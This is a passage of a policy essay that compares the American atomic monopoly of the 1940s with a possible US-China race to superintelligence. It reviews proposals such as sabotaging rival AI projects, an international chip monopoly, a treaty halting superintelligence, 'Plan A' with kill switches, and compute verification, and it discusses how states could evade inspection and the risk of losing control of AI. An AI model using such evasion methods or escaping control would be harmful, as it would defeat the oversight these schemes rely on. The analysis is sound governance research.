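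Inspection remained unacceptable to the Soviet Union after it built its own bomb. In 1963, fourteen years after the first Soviet test, American analysts still thought Moscow's main worry was that inspectors would find targets for an American first strike. By 1987 the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, so a scanner at one factory gate could hardly help an attacker disarm it.

### Does control need rough parity?

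The order of events suggests that rivals can agree on control only when they are roughly equal. Talks failed while the United States had a monopoly, the first modest agreements came after the Soviet Union had built an arsenal, and limits on missiles came once it had caught up with the United States in launchers. The Soviet Union's rejection of the 1964 freeze fits this pattern. Once both superpowers had bombs, they also shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting them, which made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. In 1946, such a treaty would have barred the Soviet Union itself from building a bomb.

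But unequal states have often made agreements. The United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000 when they signed the test ban. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Germany had to accept Allied inspectors after the First World War, and Iran accepted IAEA inspectors in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an agreement between unequal states.

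Parity has not guaranteed agreement either. The superpowers were roughly equal from the early 1970s, but the US Senate never approved the second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, and talks on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 1983. Parity is also easy to find once an agreement has been signed. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, which was ahead in warheads and bombers, and both governments could call this a fair balance.

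The historical record suggests that a state will rarely agree to stay behind when it expects to catch up. In 1946 Stalin expected to catch up, as did the Soviet leaders who refused the freeze. Japan accepted a lower naval ratio for about a decade, then demanded equality and left the treaties. The test ban was a smaller concession for the weaker side, since the Soviet Union could keep testing underground and building more bombs. States that accepted a lasting disadvantage usually had a patron, received something in return or had no choice.

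Mutual vulnerability, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, may matter more for arms control than equal numbers of warheads. A state that can retaliate has less to fear from inspectors and from a rival's extra warheads. That would help explain the timing of the missile agreements, but mutual vulnerability has also lasted through many years without any agreement.

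### From New START to the Shenzhen declaration

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, entered into force in February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine.

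In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. The two countries then had no legally binding limits on their long-range weapons. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted it to include China and to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons.

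It is unclear whether an informal limit replaced the treaty. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported an understanding to keep to its terms for at least six months while the two sides negotiated. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed "an understanding", but according to RFE/RL, a senior State Department official said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement. Russia's foreign minister said that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Without inspections or data exchanges, each government has to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether the other is staying within them.

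China has refused to join the United States and Russia in nuclear cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. It has about 620 warheads, while they have roughly 4,000 each in their military stockpiles. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world's military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, some 130 more than a year earlier.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no limits or timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a possible change in China's position, since Xi did not repeat its usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for halting their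 build-up. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. No negotiations were under way by early December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

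In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the old New START limit. All three are already below it, and satellites can count the missiles and bombers, so this would be a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's sense. It would also leave China room to grow, which the 1964 freeze did not offer the Soviet Union. Lewis admits that the pledge would not limit warheads. SALT I did not limit them either, and after 1972 both superpowers added thousands by fitting several to each missile.

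## Whether a lead in AI provokes rivals as the atomic monopoly did

Writers on AI and national security have revived much of the argument of the late 1940s and applied it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built superintelligence, but these writers think it could follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled people at most mental work. If the first country to build superintelligence could gain lasting dominance, its rivals would have to race to build their own, steal the leader's, or strike before the leader finished.

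### Why being first might be decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of dominance that a lead in AI could give a state. New drones or cyberweapons might let the state subdue its adversaries without affecting their nuclear deterrents. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance, for example through sensors that could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or defences that could stop every missile.

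The change could come quickly because AI can do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. They call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion" and suggest that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a country with a six-month head start would make five years of ordinary progress before its rival began. By contrast, owning atomic bombs did not help a country build more of them.

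James Fearon, who described the commitment problem, doubts that research would turn into military power so fast. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that a brilliantly designed weapon still has to be built in factories, and that armed forces then have to make thousands of small decisions before they can use it.

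### The case for seeking the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a June 2024 essay that the United States should race to stay well ahead of China, because he feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He also thought that a lead would make AI safer, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He argued that the leader could use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Groves had similarly argued in 1945 that a continuing American lead would help preserve world peace.

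American officials more often simply talk about winning. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump's administration seeks "global AI dominance", and he has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Some company leaders also expect a lead to last. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

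The case for an American race to lead in AI is strongest if China will race whatever the United States does. Stalin would probably have built a bomb anyway, so American restraint could have changed little. But if China is not yet racing, an American race could turn it into the competitor Americans fear.

### The case that racing defeats itself

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race. The United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or one of the racers might lose control of its AI. They think a race would make loss of control more likely, because building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, Arthur Compton thought no one should accept more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting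 the atmosphere.

Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China doing nothing while the United States finishes, and then either accepting American terms or having its government overthrown without more harm than Americans could bear. The plan also requires an American government willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that under Trump. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States. The late 1940s support their first objection, since Stalin did not accept the American control plan even when only the United States had a finished bomb.

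Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over apparently harmless computing. Clear signs of runaway progress in one country might change that. Taiwan, which China claims, also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, worries that AI could transform the balance within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War rivals had years to work out deterrence and set up ways to talk.

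### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that "US-associated actors" invented and spread almost all of the story that China is racing. American technology companies use that story in their lobbying and have an interest in exaggerating it.

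Other evidence supports this view. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese companies aim for efficiency while American ones push performance as far as their chips allow. But Chinese companies may aim for efficiency only because they have fewer advanced chips.

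But China's government has set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge a report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies have also worked hard to catch up, both through their own research and by other means. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the output of a better one).

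All of this would also make sense for a country that wanted AI for economic growth. China's silence about superintelligence is weak evidence too, because Stalin signed his decree in secret and belittled the bomb in public. A Chinese crash programme would probably need huge data centres, which satellites can spot, so it would be harder to hide than Kurchatov's laboratory. Rendall and colleagues' judgement is reasonable on the public evidence, but it describes only the present, and they warn that talk of a race could push China into one. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

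### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that any capable state would sabotage a foreign AI project that threatened its survival rather than wait to see who wins. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Most discussions cast China as the saboteur and the United States as the target, but Delaney points out that Russia might have more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

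The attacks would rise in severity:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn how far the project has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often. Training often goes wrong by itself, so the developers may not notice.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or power plants.
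5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

The clearest trigger for sabotage would be the start of an intelligence recursion. If the project succeeded, other states would be at the leader's mercy, and if its developers lost control, everyone would be in danger. A government that expected rivals to disable its project before completion would see little point in spending a fortune to seek a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical because burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

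"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, recommends that governments keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by rivals, much as the superpowers kept themselves vulnerable to nuclear attack by restricting missile defences in 1972. It also recommends that governments put large data centres far from cities, tell each other what would provoke an attack, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

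A promise not to abuse superintelligence would probably not reassure China, because nothing could hold the United States to it afterwards. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. Delaney mentions the partial remedy of training the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would restrict itself in this way.

### Objections and replies

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies a missile strike. Rivals may misjudge how far a project has progressed. Sabotage may only delay the project, since the victim can rebuild or spread its training over many sites. The attacker also risks retaliation. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently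 damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is partly misplaced, because their scheme relies on stopping a project, not on retaliation. The scheme therefore resembles the threat of preventive war in Debs and Monteiro's model. They consider an intelligence recursion a clear enough trigger, and in most projections they know of, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to react. They also think that vague threats can deter. For example, no one has tested the limits of American restraint by shutting down the country's power grid, even though it is unclear exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

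Other critics doubt that rivals would have time to act or that the threat would change the leader's mind. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that the scheme depends on whether rivals can monitor progress and stop it before it produces superintelligence, and he thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, a research institute, observe that a government that gives up its project is about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined government would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a fair reply, but it is a much weaker claim than that sabotage would prevent a bid for monopoly.

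The historical record is not encouraging for the scheme of deterring rivals' AI projects with the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell's proposal to threaten the Soviet Union with war and the American plans to cripple China's nuclear programme, but neither led to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their idea to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the 2025 bombing of Iran and Israel's raid on Osirak both left inspectors knowing less than before. Sabotage might likewise drive AI projects into hidden or protected sites, where rivals could not monitor them as the scheme requires.

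Delaney estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American work by six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three would happen is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are guesses, but they show that the scheme can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

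### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

Fearon rejects the premise that a lead in AI would give one great power command over another. To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading power would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stocks at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate the chance of success.

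The rival could also respond cheaply by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, building decoys, randomizing its movements, or smuggling bombs into the leader's cities. Fearon cites North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If he is right, there is no good reason for panic or a costly arms race over who gets to AGI first.

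Rendall and colleagues accept that countermeasures might work but find Fearon too confident about a technology nobody can yet describe. They compare people speculating about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a reason to be cautious about any prediction, including that AI would bring dominance. They also argue that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He expects that states would build more and different nuclear weapons if AI seemed to threaten their deterrents, and that this would create its own dangers.

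### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the lead depend on how researchers measure it. Many compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones American, so this comparison gives a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
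| Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open-weight and leading American models | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months, as a forecast |

Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's figure comes from *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware. The private tests in *How far behind are open models?* are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thinks the gap could grow because of American export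 controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. A percentage difference in test scores does not show how long it would take to catch up.

The lead also changes from month to month. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one independent index in October. By early December, Kimi was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

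A fair estimate of the American lead over China in released models is four to nine months. The true lead may be longer, because American laboratories have stronger models than they release. It might also shrink more slowly than these figures suggest if the United States slowed down. Tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that some of China's progress comes from American models, so a slowdown would leave China less to copy.

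### AI and the bomb compared

| | The bomb, 1945–1949 | AI, late 2026 | Effect on a rival's reason to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the lead | Four years | Four to nine months | Weaker, unless AI research suddenly speeds up |
| Visibility | Weapon proven, number of bombs secret | Released models open to testing, the strongest ones hidden | Stronger |
| Developers | One government | Competing companies | Mostly stronger |
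| Civil value | Distant | Large and immediate | Stronger for building AI, weaker for trying to be first |
| Finishing line | A working bomb | None | Weaker for being first, stronger for keeping up |
| Holder's control of the technology | Secure | Uncertain | Weaker for racing, stronger for sabotage |
| Rival's nuclear deterrent | None | China already has one | Weaker |

After Hiroshima, Stalin faced a weapon he did not have and did not know how soon he could build. China is months behind the United States in AI and can already destroy American cities. As long as both remain true, the American lead gives China much less reason for a crash programme than Hiroshima gave Stalin. Recursive self-improvement could change this quickly by turning a lead of a few months into a very large difference in capability.

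Secrecy adds to the danger. Outsiders can test the models that American laboratories release, which shows them the minimum those laboratories can do but not the maximum. AI is also harder to measure than a stock of aircraft or missiles, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Good spies would reduce this uncertainty, and Brundage cites RAND experts who judged the leading companies years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. A rival that can steal the best models has less need to race for them. Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb similarly saved Soviet scientists time.

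Truman could have ordered his government's laboratories to stop work on the bomb, but an American president who wanted to slow AI down would have to restrain several companies that compete with each other as well as with China. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if others do. Beijing could therefore doubt an American promise of restraint even if the president meant it. But Beijing can also attribute much of what it sees to commercial competition rather than hostile intent.

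Civil uses give China a reason to develop AI even if it feels no threat. Atomic power was still a hope in 1946, but companies already sell AI, so a government that gave it up would sacrifice economic growth. A country can benefit from these uses without being first, and they make a data centre look less like a weapons plant. They also make it hard to tell whether a country wants better products or dominance.

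The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly with a single test. Delaney stresses that superintelligence has no such threshold and that only the gap in capability matters. A rival that stays close behind may be safe without ever leading, but unlike some states with a few bombs, it cannot stop advancing and still feel secure.

Governments in the 1940s faced no real counterpart to the danger of losing control of AI, since a bomb has no goals of its own. A government that took this danger seriously would have less reason to race, because winning could be as disastrous as losing. It would also have more reason to stop the leader, because catching up would not protect it from another country's uncontrolled AI. A government that thought the danger remote would worry only about being dominated by the leader.

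## Proposals to control advanced AI while one country leads

Many researchers who want governments to slow the development of superintelligence look to the atomic talks of 1946 for guidance, although those talks failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Hatz found that the comparison is often useful even where the two technologies differ. Writers use it to describe strategic problems precisely, to identify mistakes, or to show that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously. Because Hatz chose only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, her review is better evidence of how writers use the comparison than of whether it is valid.

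### Lessons from 1946

In a 2025 report that Hatz discusses, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that an AI plan that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. They expect no broad agreement until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. The warning fits what Soviet officials said in 1946, though a fairer plan might also have failed.

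Chinese leaders could see a treaty as a way to keep China behind, but some American critics worry that it would help China catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States would obey a treaty because its courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. The institute adds that China gains most if everyone else slows down, because it is behind.

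Zaidi and Dafoe argue that after a shock like Hiroshima, ideas that would normally seem naive can become official policy, even with the support of hard-headed officials, but that this support fades quickly. They also warn that opening talks raises public hopes and may offend allies, as Byrnes offended Britain and France by bargaining directly with Moscow in December 1945. Domestic politics also gets in the way. In 1946 American scientists put far more effort into keeping atomic energy under civilian control at home than into studying the plans for international control. They caution, however, that 1946 is a single case.

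One idea is for the leading AI project to use its lead to make AI safe at the last moment. Hatz reports that Toby Ord expects rival projects to stay close behind the leader and leave it little time for safety work, because Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite its strict security.

Campaigners and bloggers draw simpler conclusions. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Signore Galilei (2026), in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, suggests that an agency with limited enforcement powers may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology.

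### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think governments should reconsider an international monopoly. An international body would control the supply of advanced chips, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium, and nobody could build the most powerful AI without it. Countries could still write code and analyse data. If no country may own enough chips for a dangerous project, inspectors do not have to work out what each country is doing with its chips. The American consultants saw the same advantage in international control of uranium in 1946.

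Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two safeguards against misuse. Large training runs could require digital keys held by several powers, so that no single power could start one. The body could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons.

They take such a drastic idea seriously partly because they found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972, without inspections, when the great powers already had nuclear weapons. The treaty on missile defences restricted systems that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once better ones seemed possible. The naval treaty of 1922 may be an exception. It stopped most battleship building for ten years, although navies could still build cruisers, submarines and aircraft instead.

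A monopoly would need even more trust than a treaty, because a country that captured the body that held it would control the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this danger and do not claim that a monopoly is the most feasible option. Other papers borrow more cautiously from the 1946 plan. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the Authority as a precedent for a body that would mainly give more countries access to advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines an international inspection agency and a non-proliferation agreement for chips with a joint project led by the United States and its allies. China would be outside that project, so Boudreaux's warning applies to Belfield's plan.

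### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence built with today's methods likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join. Both would give up the chance to build superintelligence first, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks.

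The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody could train a model at all. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many for its R1 model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could do as they liked.

Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do part of the monitoring.

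Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, an unmonitored training run just below the lower threshold could match today's results from a run a hundred times larger in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that a halt might also have to cover research that would make cheating easier to hide, such as training one model across many scattered sites.

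A violator would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then the other members would use whatever means they had to disrupt its project. These threats might work against a small country. If the United States or China cheated, the other would have to choose between confronting a great power and tolerating the violation. Baruch's "swift, and sure punishment" had the same weakness.

The treaty might also look less equal than intended. It would deny the United States the main prize of its lead, but American companies could keep using the strongest existing models while Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as support grew.

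### Plan A and a more modest bargain

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, then pause until 2040 to work on safety. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open.

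Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did, without a global regulator. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an online summary of the plan, about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

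Plan A also proposed making progress reversible. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing it. Each might hold a remote "kill switch" for the other's new data centres, or both could build theirs in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, next to China, and China in Canada, next to the United States. Each could then destroy the other's new chips without attacking the other's territory.

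*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips. The rest could still be dangerous, since 1.5 per cent of every 10 million chips is 150,000. Scher and colleagues likewise argue of their own treaty that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share of the total. According to Plan A, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is a good argument for the years before 2035, but the open projects would not be advancing during the pause.

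In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a much less demanding bargain. The United States and China would declare every large training run in advance and let a joint technical body check records of chip use. Neither would have to stop training, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise. Daley stresses that the two sides would accept this only if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that did expect this would want to keep its progress secret.

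### If the agreement collapses halfway

If the Baruch Plan had collapsed after the survey, the United States would have had the advantage. Asking who would benefit if an agreement collapsed partway gives different answers for the AI proposals.

| Proposal | What each side gives up | What others check | Where each side stands after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| International monopoly | Both: their own most advanced projects | The supply of chips | Whoever can seize the body's data centres gains most, unless rivals can lock or destroy them |
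| Halt treaty | Both: large training runs and some research. US: its chance to finish first | Chips, data centres and researchers | Both: have chips and can restart quickly. US: has more chips and better models |
| Plan A | Both: secrecy about research, then five years of progress | Chips, data centres and research | Both: lose the data centres built since signing. US: cannot take back the research it has shown |
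| Declared training runs | Both: secrecy about large runs | Records of chip use | Both: keep everything they have built. Each knows more about the other's capacity |

The 1946 Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to make the irreversible disclosure. Under Plan A, the United States would have more to lose from openness because it knows more that China could use. This makes Plan A fairer to China than the Baruch Plan was to the Soviet Union, but harder to get Washington to accept. A kill switch can destroy chips, but it can't undo the disclosure of an algorithm. A government might also use its kill switch in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

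The halt treaty's greatest weakness is how quickly either side could restart. Scher and colleagues consider destroying the chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely instead on inspectors and the threat of enforcement. The American consultants of 1946 made a similar compromise when they left working plants on national soil and counted on a year's warning.

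Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that any offer could persuade a country with a large lead to give it up. They therefore think verified limits are easiest to agree on before either side pulls far ahead. By this reasoning, with the American lead at four to nine months, now is a better time to agree on limits than later. But they also warn that limits that keep rivals level could leave several countries on the verge of a breakthrough, each with a strong reason to cheat.

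### How long a pause could last

Gan modelled how the danger of cheating changes during a pause in which the two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a country that secretly resumed work after two years would have 16 times as much as at the start. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so that country's research would go four times as fast.

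The follower in this example starts six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81 per cent of its progress at first comes from learning what the leader has done, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. If the follower began cheating two years into a joint pause, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time, so it needs closer monitoring as the pause goes on. Eventually the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs what one of the countries gains from the agreement.

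| Conditions in Gan's example | How long both sides have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, and they depend on countries adding chips throughout the pause. Limiting new chips would make the warning time shrink more slowly. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the secrets inspectors learn may be a larger drawback, in which case a real agreement could fail sooner.

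The example also gives a reason to doubt that rough parity makes control easier, even if an agreement between equals may look fairer. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That would leave less time to catch it cheating, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Inspection without spying

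Daley places the data centres that train advanced AI between missile silos and biological laboratories in how hard they are to inspect. Outsiders can find them, but a single centre may serve a commercial chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might need to know how many chips the site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The same information would also reveal how fast the country could mobilize its computing power and how a leading company trains its models.

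Engineers are working on ways to check computing use without revealing its content. For example, a chip could keep a tamper-evident record of its work, and a company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show inspectors that the record complied with the limit without disclosing the record itself. Scher and colleagues note that such remote checks are at an early stage and that an owner could evade them if nobody knew where the chips were.

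Even harmless-looking records can reveal secrets when an analyst combines enough of them. Daley notes that repeated reports on total chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and study it later with better AI. He fears a cycle in which a government worried about spying restricts what inspectors see, which raises more doubt about cheating and prompts the other side to demand more access.

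Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The inspection system would separate whether a country is complying from all other information, and the inspected country could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited tasks. Daley admits that nobody has shown the approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

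Even with better technology, governments would still have to decide how much doubt they could accept. In the test ban talks of early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington demanded seven, but no scientist had calculated either number. American opponents of a complete ban pointed out that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion by detonating it in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but difficult to do without leaving other traces. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to cite similarly unlikely methods of cheating. He suggests that both countries test verification methods together before they negotiate, as an international group of scientists did for two decades before the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996.

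A more basic objection is that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. Daley writes that a deal on AI may have no comparable basis if superintelligence would give its first owner a lasting monopoly. However, both countries may prefer a limit to a gamble while neither knows who would finish first. Even a country that is sure of winning has a reason to stop if it fears losing control of its own AI. Both arguments depend on what leaders believe and could fail just when one country thinks it is about to succeed.

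### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which restricts one use of AI but not its development. In July 2026, two months after President Trump met Xi in Beijing, Sheehan (2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under this approach, which he called modest and pragmatic but vital, each country would work on the safety of its own AI without a binding treaty.

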